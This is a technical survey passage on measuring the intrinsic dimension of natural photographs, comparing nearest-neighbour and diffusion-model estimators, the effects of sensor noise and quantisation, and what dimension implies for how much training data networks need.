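The spectrum alone produces a steep rise in dimension as noise falls. It also sets an upper limit, because no set of pictures can have a higher average dimension than the Gaussian with the same spectrum. A denoiser that multiplies each pattern by λ/(λ + t) makes the same average error on any distribution with that spectrum, and the optimal denoiser does at least as well. Photographs fall well below this limit at moderate noise, so they must have structure that the spectrum does not describe.

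A Gaussian model also fails to explain why dimension differs between photographs, because almost every picture drawn from it would have the same dimension at a given noise level. Ruderman and Bialek found that woodland photographs are far from Gaussian, even after local linear filtering. The filter outputs became nearly Gaussian only after a "gain control" step adjusted them for local signal strength. This suggests that a photograph is roughly a patchwork of Gaussian regions whose contrast varies.

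### Smooth regions and texture

In the Gaussian model, dividing a picture's contrast by 10 divides every variance by 100, so the picture reaches any given dimension at a noise variance 100 times lower. At t = 0.001, the model gives 4,000 dimensions for a picture with ordinary contrast, 1,500 for one with a tenth of the contrast and 360 for one with a thirtieth. If half of a picture is gravel and the other half is sky with a thirtieth of the gravel's contrast, the whole picture has roughly 2,200 dimensions. Pictures therefore differ in dimension partly because some have a larger share of smooth areas than others.

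Edges and other oriented patterns lower the dimension further. In *The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images*, Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues (2014) applied two filters to a photograph, each responding to brightness changes in a particular direction, and measured how strongly the two responses were correlated in a small neighbourhood around each location. In many places the correlation was high, so the pairs of responses lay close to a line instead of spreading over a plane. The correlations were typically lower when they applied the same filters to noise with the photograph's spectrum. They were also low when the photograph was kept but the filters' phases were scrambled, which destroys the filters' shape and keeps their frequencies. The effect therefore depends on both real image structure and filters suited to it.

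By the formula for a Gaussian, local structure of this kind lowers dimension at coarse scales but has little effect at fine ones. Two responses with variance 1 and correlation 0.95 have a variance of 1.95 along one diagonal and 0.05 along the other. At a noise variance of 0.3, their effective dimensionality is 1.0, compared with 1.5 for two uncorrelated responses. At a noise variance of 0.001, it is 1.98, because the variance along even the narrow diagonal is well above the noise.

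Hénaff and colleagues then optimised their filters to make the responses in each neighbourhood as low-dimensional as possible while still allowing accurate reconstruction of the picture. This produced a blurring filter, a fine-detail filter and a set of oriented filters. They could build a nearly identical picture from only the local variances and correlations of the responses. Removing the weakest directions in each neighbourhood, relative to its overall strength, reduced noise but kept the oriented structure. Strengthening those directions added artificial texture. Their measure describes how responses vary from place to place within one picture, not how many ways the whole picture can change, so it explains a source of low dimension but doesn't give a number for it.

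Patches with strong and weak directions like these should also appear to have more dimensions when the collection is larger. In d dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of patches. Doubling the collection brings the nearest neighbour about 7% closer if d is 10, but only about 1% closer if d is 64. Nearest neighbours in a larger collection therefore lie within smaller neighbourhoods, where the weak directions begin to contribute noticeably to the distances between patches.

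### Sensor noise

A camera pixel counts electrons released by light, and a count that averages n fluctuates by about √n. If a pixel is full at N electrons, the variance of its recorded brightness is b/N, where b is the true brightness between 0 and 1. For N = 10,000 and b = 0.5, the variance is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is a standard deviation of about two of the 256 brightness steps. In dim light, a camera might treat 500 electrons as full brightness, and the variance for the same b would be 10⁻³. Shrinking a picture reduces the noise. If it averages every 36 pixels into one and their noise is independent, a variance of 5 × 10⁻⁵ falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

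This noise is part of the stored picture, so a denoiser trained on stored pictures has to treat it as content. In a 64 by 64 photograph of a featureless grey wall, sensor noise of variance v makes each pixel contribute v/(v + t) to the effective dimensionality.

| Added noise variance t | Dimension if v = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Dimension if v = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 195 | 6 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,365 | 57 |
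| 10⁻⁵ | 3,413 | 503 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,016 | 2,389 |

Sensor noise takes over when t falls to about v, and below that the wall looks nearly as high-dimensional as gravel.

In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with real cameras. They filmed scale models of landscapes and towns under a bright reference light and five levels of simulated night, from a full moon to an overcast, moonless sky. A motorised platform repeated the same movements, so the frames match pixel for pixel. Two nearest-neighbour estimators gave a dimension of about 2 to 3 for both the reference frames and the brightest night level. The estimate rose to about 7 at the second level, 20 at the third and between 31 and 36 at the darkest. The scene did not change, so the increase must come from the recording, and Rueff and colleagues attribute it to noise.

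The absolute values are low because consecutive video frames are very similar and because nearest-neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions. With enough frames, independent noise in every pixel would give a dimension equal to the number of pixels. At the darkest level the noise was much stronger than the scene, yet the estimate was still below 40. The experiment also shows how a difference in lighting could be mistaken for a difference in content, since photographs of the same places taken by day and by night could have very different estimated dimensions.

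### Rounding to 256 levels

Rounding has opposite effects at different scales. A brightness step is 1/256, so if rounding errors are spread evenly within half a step either way, their variance is 1/(12 × 256²), or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. As long as the added noise is larger than a step, these errors act like a little extra sensor noise. In smooth pictures they raise the dimension by about the amount in the last column of the table.

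At lower noise, a denoiser can tell which level a pixel had. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to have any level and its neighbours give no information about it. It then contributes almost exactly 1 to the effective dimensionality when the noise has a standard deviation of half a step, 0.79 at 0.3 of a step, 0.24 at 0.2 and practically zero at 0.1. In terms of variance, the contribution falls from almost 1 to almost zero between about t = 4 × 10⁻⁶ and t = 2 × 10⁻⁷. Guth and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ as the limit of resolution, which is cautious because it is close to the square of one step.

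### Scene and recording

Edges, the falling spectrum and the contrast between smooth and textured regions come from the scene, while sensor noise and rounding come entirely from the recording. The radius at which a moving edge changes from two dimensions to one depends on the pixel width, and on the lens blur if that is wider.

The denoising errors reported by Guth and colleagues limit how much of the measured dimension can come from recording noise. At t = 3 × 10⁻⁵, their network removed 40% of the added noise on average, which would be impossible if a typical picture contained independent sensor noise with a variance above about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Noise of that strength would contribute at most about 600 of the 3,300 dimensions they found at t = 10⁻³, so most of the dimension at that level comes from the photographed scenes or from structure the network failed to learn. At t = 3 × 10⁻⁵, the same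 noise could account for all of the measured dimension.

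## Whether the estimates can be trusted and why they disagree

The highest nearest-neighbour estimate for ImageNet is 43 dimensions. The denoising errors that Guth and colleagues reported for small colour photographs give an average of 3,300 at mild noise and 160 when the noise is as strong as the whole range from black to white. Most of this gap arises because the two methods measure neighbourhoods of very different sizes. The rest comes from errors in the methods, some of them large.

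### How far away the nearest photograph is

Suppose N images evenly fill a d-dimensional region of radius R. A ball of radius r around one image then contains about N(r/R)^d of them. The nearest neighbour lies roughly where this number reaches 1, at

r/R = N^(−1/d).

Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, derives the same dependence on N for any smooth distribution. ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million photographs, which gives these distances:

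| Dimension d | Distance to the nearest neighbour, as a share of R | Growth in N needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 16 times |
| 10 | 25% | 1,000 times |
| 43 | 72% | 9 trillion times |
| 3,300 | 99.6% | 10^993 times |

In 1992, the mathematical physicists Eckmann and Ruelle worked out what this means for methods that count close pairs. N images form about N²/2 pairs, and the share of pairs closer than a fraction ρ of the data's full extent is about ρ^d. A method that measures how this share grows from ρ upwards needs at least a few pairs that close. Ignoring the factor of 2, N²ρ^d must exceed 1, so

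d < 2 log N / log(1/ρ).

For 1.28 million images, the limits are:

| Smallest distance used, ρ | Largest measurable dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 267 |
| 0.99 | 2,800 |

An estimate of 43 can therefore only describe distances greater than about half the extent of the data. Despite this limit, an estimator can return a larger number. For example, Pope and colleagues got at least 136 for CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise. But because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, a value of 136 can only describe distances above about 85% of the full extent.

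To compare these distances with a noise level, we need to know how far apart two clean pictures can be for a denoiser to still confuse them. Noise moves a picture by σ√D, but most of this movement is away from the photographs, and the denoiser removes it. The distance between the true picture and the denoiser's estimate is therefore a better guide. The average squared error is t times the effective dimensionality, so this distance is typically the square root of that product.

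| Noise variance t | Average effective dimensionality | Typical distance from the true picture to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,300 | 1.8 |
| 0.03 | 970 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 160 | 12.6 |

If each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, two random colour photographs of this size are about 39 apart. If such photographs varied in 43 dimensions, the nearest of 1.28 million to any given one would be about 28 away. The nearest-neighbour estimate therefore belongs below the last row of the table, where the noise would be stronger. At t = 10, for instance, the average effective dimensionality cannot exceed 77, because a denoiser that always guessed the average photograph would have a squared error of only 768, which is about 77 times t. An estimate in the forties at that scale is compatible with 3,300 dimensions at t = 0.001.

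### Why fewer neighbours give lower estimates

Effective dimensionality rises as the noise falls, but Pope and colleagues' estimates seem to fall at smaller scales. Using fewer neighbours restricts the estimate to a smaller neighbourhood, and their ImageNet figure drops from 43 at k = 20 to 26 at k = 3.

Changing the number of neighbours hardly changes the scale, however. In 43 dimensions, the twentieth neighbour is only about 5% farther away than the third, so something else must explain a 40% drop in the estimated dimension.

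The likely explanation is that the published figures were corrected twice for the same bias. A single estimate is too high on average by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2). Either replacing the k − 1 in the formula with k − 2 or, as MacKay and Ghahramani suggested, averaging the inverses of the estimates and then inverting the result corrects this. Doing both makes the result too low by the same factor, which is 2 at k = 3 and 1.06 at k = 20. The table shows the published figures multiplied by this factor to undo the second correction.

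| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| SVHN | 18 | 18.7 | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22 | 24 | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 28 | 28.1 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet | 52 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Rescaling the estimates removes most of their dependence on k. Near-duplicate photographs would also lower the estimates at small k, but to explain the pattern they would have to do so by about the same factor in all five collections. Separate measurements on MNIST support the arithmetic explanation. *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds* (Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their 2022 study, reports nearest-neighbour estimates of 14.1 with five neighbours and 13.3 with twenty. These are close to the rescaled figures, while the original figure for five neighbours was 11.

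The remaining ImageNet trend is a fall in estimated dimension from 52 to 45 as the neighbourhood grows, the same direction as with noise. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) also reports that nearest-neighbour estimates fell as k grew for points on a five-dimensional sphere.

### Errors that grow with the true dimension

Nearest-neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer show that the error grows drastically with the true dimension, so it matters much more for modern image data than for the small examples in older papers. Stanczuk and colleagues measured this error on spheres and on artificial pictures, including a family of squares that filled a flat subspace and a family of blurred blobs that formed a curved surface. Local PCA, the third method in the table, counts the directions in which a picture's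 neighbours vary appreciably.

| Data | True dimension | Nearest neighbours (5) | Nearest neighbours (20) | Local PCA | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 35.5 | 34.0 | 51 | 51 |
| Blobs | 20 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 20 | 21 |
| Blobs | 100 | 39.7 | 35.3 | 18 | 98 |
| Squares | 100 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 78 | 100 |

The nearest-neighbour estimates are nearly the same whether the true dimension is 50 or 100. An estimate in the forties for ImageNet is therefore weak evidence against a dimension of several hundred, even at the large distances where the estimate applies.

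Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, attributes underestimates of dimension to boundaries. In a high-dimensional cube, most points lie close to a face, so a typical point's neighbourhood extends beyond the data. As its radius r grows, the neighbourhood therefore gains points more slowly than r^d, where d is the true dimension. For 32,000 points in a 50-dimensional cube, the estimate was 34 using the two nearest neighbours and 30 using the 16th and 32nd nearest.

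### Dimension inside a neural network

Researchers also apply these estimators inside neural networks, where each layer turns a picture into a new list of numbers. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the pointwise dimension of these lists cannot rise from one layer to the next. Nearly all layers are Lipschitz maps, which means that for some number L, two inputs a distance s apart always give outputs at most Ls apart. Everything within r of an input x therefore ends up within Lr of its output. If M(r) is the mass within r of x before the layer, and M′(Lr) is the mass within Lr of its output afterwards, then

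M′(Lr) ≥ M(r).

If M(r) shrinks like r^d as r goes to zero, M′ cannot shrink any faster, so its exponent is at most d.

The estimates rise through the early layers of almost every network that researchers have examined. Schulte and Rügamer found that they also rise within single ImageNet classes, so a mixture of classes with different dimensions cannot explain the rise. The true pointwise dimension falls or stays level from layer to layer, and estimates that were always too low by the same percentage would do the same. The estimates therefore do not track the pointwise dimension even in relative terms.

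The proof applies only in the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. At a fixed radius, a layer can raise the local dimension. For example, a layer that makes the strip of length 1 and thickness 0.01 a hundred times thicker turns it into a unit square. The pointwise dimension is 2 before and after, but the local dimension at a radius of 0.05 rises from 1 to 2. A rising estimate may therefore correctly describe the data at the distances between neighbours.

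Schulte and Rügamer's explanation fits this reading. In the early layers of language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios move closer to 1, which raises the estimate. The estimates also rise and fall with the entropy of the data's variances, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting the estimates as a measure of this spread.

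The theorem has no direct consequence for estimates made on pixels, since no layer comes before the pixels. But many researchers treat nearest-neighbour estimates as lower limits on the true dimension. If they are right, the pointwise dimension of the pixel data must be at least as high as the highest estimate in any later layer, and because the estimates rise after the first layer, the pixel estimate must be too low.

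### Eight methods on the same pictures

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators on 6,742 handwritten 1s from MNIST and on 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The face pictures vary in only three ways, two for camera position and one for lighting. The table shows six of the eight estimators.

| Method | Handwritten 1s | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| TLE, which also uses the distances between neighbours | 7.9 | 4.7 |
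| Levina and Bickel's estimator | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Wasserstein, which compares random samples of different sizes | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Local PCA | 15.4 | 10.1 |
| CA-PCA, a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature | 84.7 | 25.7 |

CA-PCA was one of the most accurate methods on artificial surfaces, where it was nearly exact with 2,000 points. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux think it fails on pictures because many small variances add up. But those variances are real differences between pictures, and they would count as dimensions at a finer scale. The diffusion-based estimate for the 1s, 66, is also much closer to 85 than to 8. Researchers often quote a range of 8 to 11 for this digit, but that range comes from earlier estimates, so agreement with it is weak evidence that a method is accurate.

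The comparison also illustrates what Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call the noise-curvature dilemma. Most methods assume that the neighbours of a point lie on a nearly flat patch of surface. If the neighbourhood is smaller than the noise, the noise scatters the points in every direction and the estimate is too high. If the neighbourhood is large, the surface bends within it and the assumption of flatness fails.

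In one test on 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere in ten-dimensional space, changing the sphere's radius from 0.01 to 100 did not affect the dimension estimates when there was no noise, because each neighbourhood still covered the same share of the sphere. With noise, all eight estimates rose, and they worsened faster on a smaller sphere. In a comparison across 18 surfaces, quadrupling the number of points did not improve the estimates when the data were noisy.

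In a 64 by 64 grey picture, independent noise of one brightness step per pixel puts two pictures of the same scene about 0.35 apart. Shifting an edge 16 pixels long, with a brightness difference of 0.3, by one pixel moves the picture by 1.2, and the surface bends sharply at that distance. The useful neighbourhoods are therefore between about 0.35 and 1.2 in size. The nearest of a million photographs is typically about 16 away, so a neighbourhood of that size usually contains no other photographs.

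### Looking for a plateau

You can estimate the dimension at many neighbourhood sizes and look for a range over which it stays constant. TwoNN uses the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours, which exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d) in d dimensions. Enlarging the neighbourhood in TwoNN requires discarding part of the data. Doimo describes Gride, which keeps all the data and compares the distances to the kth and 2kth nearest neighbours, for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on.

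Doimo tested Gride and TwoNN on a noisy one-dimensional spiral. The estimate was 2 when the neighbours were closer than the noise level and 1 when they were more than ten times that distance away. Gride's estimate was closer to 1 than to 2 once the neighbours were about three noise levels away, while TwoNN's was still closer to 2 at four.

For the face images, Gride's estimate stayed at about 3.5 at small scales. For the handwritten 1s, the estimates from all the methods Doimo tried rose from about 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrank.

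A stable estimate can still be wrong. Gride estimated the dimension of a two-dimensional cloud as 1.930 ± 0.001 at k = 256, because increasing k reduces the statistical error but increases the error from the cloud's boundary. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux choose k by finding the three consecutive values whose estimates differ least. With this rule, Levina and Bickel's estimator gave 13.5 for a 20-dimensional sphere, with a standard deviation of 0.1 over 100 repeats.

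Capelli asks how much data an estimate needs before it levels off. On a smooth surface, the mass near a point is proportional to r^d(1 + cr²) for small r, where c depends on the curvature and the density. The local dimension at radius r is therefore about d + 2cr². Noise acts in the opposite direction. It adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, which brings the ratios of the distances closer to 1 and raises the estimate by an amount proportional to 1/r². Since the nearest neighbour's distance is proportional to N^(−1/d), the estimate from N points is approximately

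d + C·N^(−2/d) + B·N^(2/d),

for some constants B and C. A plateau appears at sample sizes where both corrections are small.

Capelli tested the formula on simulations of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule. The distances between its ten heavy atoms have 24 independent directions of variation. The TwoNN estimate rose from 7.6 with 100 configurations to 15.6 with 200,000, without levelling off. Fits using the first correction and up to two further terms of the same kind, extrapolated to infinite N, gave 24.8, 23.5 and 25.3. The formula can therefore recover a dimension that the sample is too small to show directly. For a five-dimensional plane with noise in 100 coordinates, a fit with both corrections found the dimension to within a few percent when the noise was moderate.

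Photographs are much harder. If d = 43, a thousand times more photographs would shrink the first correction by only 27%, and if d = 1,000, by 1.4%. No realistic collection would produce a plateau, and a curve that changes this slowly is hard to extrapolate. The formula also assumes that the data lie on one smooth surface, but the dimension probably varies from one photograph to another.

### Estimates from diffusion models

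A diffusion model can provide an estimate where there are no neighbours. Stanczuk and colleagues' method of counting normal directions relies on their proof that, for data on a smooth surface, the score at a noisy picture points straight at the closest point of the surface as the noise shrinks to zero. At any noise level above zero, the scores also vary a little along the surface. The method therefore computes a singular value for each direction in pixel space, which measures how strongly the scores vary along it, and counts only the directions before the largest drop between consecutive values.

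They repeat this for several pictures and report the highest estimate. For MNIST this is 152, compared with 13 to 14 from nearest neighbours. As a check, they trained autoencoders, which compress each picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 numbers and had nearly levelled off by 152. This suggests that 14 is too low, but the error also depends on the scale of the variations, because an autoencoder captures the largest ones first.

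*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that Stanczuk and colleagues' method, with its recommended settings, often estimated a dimension close to the full number of coordinates. For a mixture of 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional pieces in an 800-dimensional space, its average error was 715. The method was also slow, taking more than 9,000 seconds per large image even though it was run on compressed versions.

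FLIPD, the method introduced in the same paper, had an average error of 14 on the same mixture and took 0.2 seconds on the large pictures. Like *LIDL*, it uses the rate at which the log density at a clean picture changes with log σ, but it needs only one trained diffusion model.

FLIPD matches Guth and colleagues' energy-based definition of effective dimensionality, except that it uses x itself where they average over noisy versions of x. The two agree on a flat sheet. But in a direction where the data are Gaussian with variance equal to the noise variance, FLIPD averages 0.75 over all images and effective dimensionality averages 0.5. The two methods can therefore give different estimates even with the same perfect network.

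Kamkari and colleagues proved that FLIPD gives the correct dimension in the limit of low noise if the data lie on a flat surface, and in 2025 Leung and colleagues extended the proof to curved surfaces. Yeats and colleagues showed the same year that a diffusion model's training loss can also serve as an estimate of dimension. The loss is the average squared error of the network's prediction of the noise, measured in units of the noise level. For a perfect network, it equals the effective dimensionality.

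These results require low noise, but trained networks are inaccurate at very low noise. Kamkari and colleagues therefore plot FLIPD against the noise level and look for the bend where the curve flattens. For points spread over the surface of a doughnut, the curve flattens at 2 and then, at higher noise, at 1, because the noise hides the doughnut's thickness and makes it look like a ring.

### Does the estimate describe the images or the network?

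Kamkari and colleagues first used a fully connected network, and the bend gave an average dimension of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST. This type of network produced poor samples of more complex images, so they switched to U-Nets. Their procedure for finding the bend then stopped giving sensible answers, and they had to choose the noise level themselves. They acknowledge as a limitation that the estimates depend strongly on the architecture.

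The true density of noisy photographs does not depend on the network used to estimate it, so if two networks give different values at the same noise level, at least one must be wrong. This makes the ranking of pictures more reliable than the numbers. With U-Nets, the correlation between FLIPD and compressed PNG size was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four datasets, compared with between −0.01 and 0.41 for local PCA. PNG size is only a rough measure of complexity, but it is computed from the pictures alone.

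Denoising error has an advantage over FLIPD because its average over held-out photographs is always an upper limit on the average effective dimensionality. If two networks disagree, the one with the lower error therefore gives the more accurate estimate. FLIPD is calculated from the length of the network's score and the sum of the score's derivatives, and errors in either can make the estimate too high or too low.

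Verbii (2026), in *One Inverse Step Is a Convex Program*, tests whether the networks obey a rule that every optimal denoiser must satisfy, whatever the data. If you move the noisy picture slightly in some direction, the estimated clean picture can't move backwards along that direction. This is because the denoiser's Jacobian is the covariance of the clean pictures that could have led to the noisy one, divided by the noise variance, and a variance cannot be negative.

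Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and on faces broke the rule in all 45 settings that Verbii tested. Measured on the noise estimate, their values were 1.26 to 4.66 times the allowed maximum. In the worst case, the estimated clean picture moved backwards 3.66 times as far as the noisy picture moved forwards. With exact scores, the measured value matched the maximum to within 3 parts in 10 million, so the fault is in the networks, not the test.

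The rule tests the worst direction, while effective dimensionality sums over thousands of directions, so a violation in one direction does not mean that the sum is badly wrong. Methods that infer tangent spaces or other geometry from individual directions are more exposed to this kind of error.

Verbii also works out the noise levels at which such measurements are valid. The noise must be well below the reach of the surface, but not so low that the network is poorly calibrated. Even with exact scores on simple surfaces, 34 of 55 settings fell outside the range in which Verbii's formula for the expected value was accurate. For one measurement of curvature on trained models, the two requirements conflicted by a factor of 3.6 to 5.6, so no noise level was valid. Because the reach for photographs is unknown, we can't tell whether a valid range exists for them.

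The sampling limits also apply to diffusion models. At t = 0.001, a typical denoising error is 1.8, and hardly any photograph in a collection of a million has another that close. The network's output at this scale therefore depends on its inductive bias, which carries over regularities from other photographs. Stanczuk and colleagues credit this bias for their accuracy on high-dimensional data. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data, but this test cannot rule out a bias that both networks share. A stronger test would train networks of very different designs and check whether their denoising errors converge to the same value.

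### Image families with known geometry

Another way to separate the effect of the images from that of the network is to use pictures whose geometry is known. To do this, Koulakis and Seibold extended dSprites and COIL-20, a set of photographs of 20 objects. For each COIL-20 object, they varied the horizontal viewing angle, the size and the orientation of the image, and sampled every combination on a dense, regular grid. The images of each object form a three-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 pixels. Comparing neighbouring images on the grid gives the surface's tangent directions, volume, curvature and reach without a nearest-neighbour search.

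These families can test whether an estimator finds the right dimension on realistic images and whether it fails where the reach is small. They can also test Verbii's range of noise levels, because the reach is known. But the calculation assumes that the images change smoothly, and hard edges break this assumption, so the results may depend on how the images are blurred and resampled.

The main limitation is that the image families with known dimension have only 1 to 4 dimensions. A grid with ten values per factor needs 10,000 pictures for four factors and 10^43 for 43 factors. Methods that agree on these families can still disagree on photographs, because nearest-neighbour methods have small errors below ten dimensions and large errors above fifty.

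Testing the estimates in higher dimensions requires families of images that need no grid. Gagneux and colleagues use sums of wave patterns, which have exactly as many dimensions as patterns, and one could use thousands. If the strengths of the patterns follow a Gaussian distribution with the spectrum of photographs, the average effective dimensionality at noise variance t is exactly the sum of λ/(λ + t), where λ is the variance of each pattern. Training a denoiser on such pictures would show how far its estimate is from the known value at every noise level. Accurate estimates on these pictures would not guarantee accuracy on photographs, which have edges and other structure that a Gaussian lacks, but a large error would cast doubt on the estimates for photographs.

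## Whether low dimension explains how much data is needed

Guth and colleagues concluded that the dimension of photographs is too high to explain how networks learn from so few pictures. What counts as too high depends on how fast the need for data grows with dimension, which depends on the smoothness of the function the network has to learn.

### How fast the error can fall

Suppose a network has to learn a function on a d-dimensional surface, such as the probability that a picture shows a cat, from n pictures whose labels are sometimes wrong. A simple method estimates the function at a new picture by averaging the labels of all training pictures within a distance h. The average is biased if h is so large that the function varies a lot within the neighbourhood, and unreliable if h is so small that the neighbourhood contains few pictures.

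The smoothness β measures how well simple formulas approximate the function over short distances. If β = 1, the function changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance, so the average is off by about h. If β = 2, the slope also changes gradually, and fitting a sloping plane to the labels reduces the error to about h². In general, fitting a polynomial of degree β − 1 leaves an error of about h^β. If the surface has volume V, about nh^d/V training pictures lie within h, and the squared random error is about V/(nh^d). The total is smallest when the two squared errors are roughly equal, at h^(2β+d) = V/n. The squared error is then about

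(V/n)^(2β/(2β+d)).

On a given surface, the squared error therefore falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), and no method can do better on every function of smoothness β. The number of pixels, D, does not appear in the exponent. Halving the squared error takes 2^(1 + d/(2β)) times as much data, which gives these multipliers:

| Dimension d | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 26 | 16,000 | 180 | 3.1 |
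| 40 | 2 million | 2,000 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2^501 | 2^251 | 67 million |

Pope and colleagues' lowest estimate of ImageNet's dimension is 26. At that dimension and smoothness β = 2, halving the squared error would mean increasing the number of pictures from 1.28 million to about 230 million. At 40 dimensions it would take 2.6 billion. So even the lowest estimates explain learning from so few photographs only if the function is also very smooth.

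Smoothness can also make up for high dimension, because the exponent depends only on the ratio d/β. A function with β = 200 on a 1,000-dimensional surface has the same multiplier as one with β = 2 on a 10-dimensional surface. But the formula leaves out constants, which can be enormous. A general polynomial of degree 19 in 40 variables has about 1.4 × 10^15 coefficients, so a method that fits such polynomials would need at least that many pictures before the multiplier of 4 applied. In practice, to be learnable, a function on a high-dimensional surface has to be simple in some more specific way than having many derivatives.

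### Low-dimensional surfaces that are hard to learn

According to Pope and colleagues, Narayanan and Niyogi showed in 2009 that the number of samples needed to learn a well-behaved boundary between two classes also grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the manifold on which the classes lie. Their bound does not depend on the ambient dimension. The condition that the boundary is well-behaved matters because a boundary that folds back and forth can be hard to learn in any dimension.

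A low-dimensional surface can also require a lot of data because it is large. An example is a thread that runs along the edges of a D-dimensional cube and visits every corner once, with its turns slightly rounded. The thread is one-dimensional and bends only gently, and separate stretches of it never come very close together. But a cube has 2^D corners, so the thread is about 2^D long. If each corner has its own unrelated label, you have to see most of the corners to learn the labels. In the formula for the squared error, d is 1 but V is about 2^D.

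Kiani and colleagues proved in 2024 that this difficulty also affects neural networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn certain networks from data on manifolds of bounded curvature. Their proof extends known hardness results for inputs at the corners of a cube. If the manifold's volume is also limited, simple interpolation between training points is enough. Low dimension therefore helps only when the volume is limited too, and nobody knows the volume of the set of photographs.

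### Classifiers trained on pictures of different dimension

The theorems describe the worst case, so Pope and colleagues tested whether real networks need more data when the dimension is higher. They used BigGAN to generate 32-by-32-pixel pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, letting 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's input numbers vary. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell the breeds apart until it classified every training picture correctly, then measured its error on 1,700 new ones. The network needed more training pictures to reach a given error when more input numbers varied.

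They then kept all 128 input numbers free and resized the pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels on a side. This had little or no effect on the amount of data needed, as the theory predicts. But this was an easy test, because they resized by copying pixels, which added no new detail to the larger versions. A camera with more pixels records finer texture, which can raise the intrinsic dimension as well as D.

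In the experiment with dogs, freeing more input numbers changes the dimension, but it also makes the pictures more varied, which increases the volume they occupy and also makes them harder to learn. The number of free inputs is only an upper limit on the dimension.

For real images, Pope and colleagues drew five random pairs of classes from each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels. Their lowest estimates of dimension were 7.5, 8.5, 11.4 and 15.4 respectively. The amount of data needed broadly followed the same order, but the learning curves crossed in places when the training sets were small, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than expected from their estimated dimensions. Four datasets in random order would match the predicted order one time in 24, and ImageNet photographs are also harder to classify than digits for reasons unrelated to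 dimension. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension matters but is not the only property that does.

Their last experiment raised the dimension of real pictures by adding random noise along a fixed set of directions, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each direction. They concluded that the change in dimension affected generalisation. But the noise also obscures the pictures. With 2,560 directions, it has a standard deviation of about 0.26 per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture, roughly as large as the variation in the photographs. A classifier would do worse on such pictures even if dimension had no effect on learning.

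### Why medical images are harder at the same dimension

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They trained six networks on four collections of natural images and seven of radiology images, such as chest X-rays and brain scans. Every task had two classes, and the training sets contained between 500 and 1,750 images. For both natural and radiology images, test loss usually rose with estimated dimension. The rise was steeper for radiology images, and their loss was much higher than that of natural images of similar dimension.

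Their explanation starts from the distance between a new picture and the closest of N training pictures, which is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits its training data exactly, and if neither the network's output nor the true label changes by more than K per unit of distance, the loss on the new picture is at most proportional to K · N^(−1/d). In logarithms,

log(loss) ≤ −(1/d) · log N + log K + constant.

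They call K the label sharpness and estimate it from 1,000 pictures as the inverse of the smallest distance between two pictures with different labels. It was about 2.5 times higher for medical images than for natural ones. This makes sense, because a small tumour changes a scan's label but hardly changes its pixels, whereas natural images from different categories usually look quite different.

The size of the effect is plausible. With 1,750 training pictures, increasing d from 10 to 40 raises N^(−1/d) from 0.47 to 0.83, a factor of 1.75, which is less than the factor of 2.5 from sharper labels. But log K adds the same amount at every dimension, so sharpness can explain why the medical curve is higher on a logarithmic scale but not why it is steeper. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that other factors could contribute. Their result supports the earlier point that dimension gives a prediction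 only if you also know how quickly the answer changes between pictures.

### Guarantees for diffusion models

A diffusion model has to learn a whole distribution, and theorists usually measure its error by the Wasserstein distance between the learned distribution and the true one. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the smallest average distance the grains must move to turn one pile into the other.

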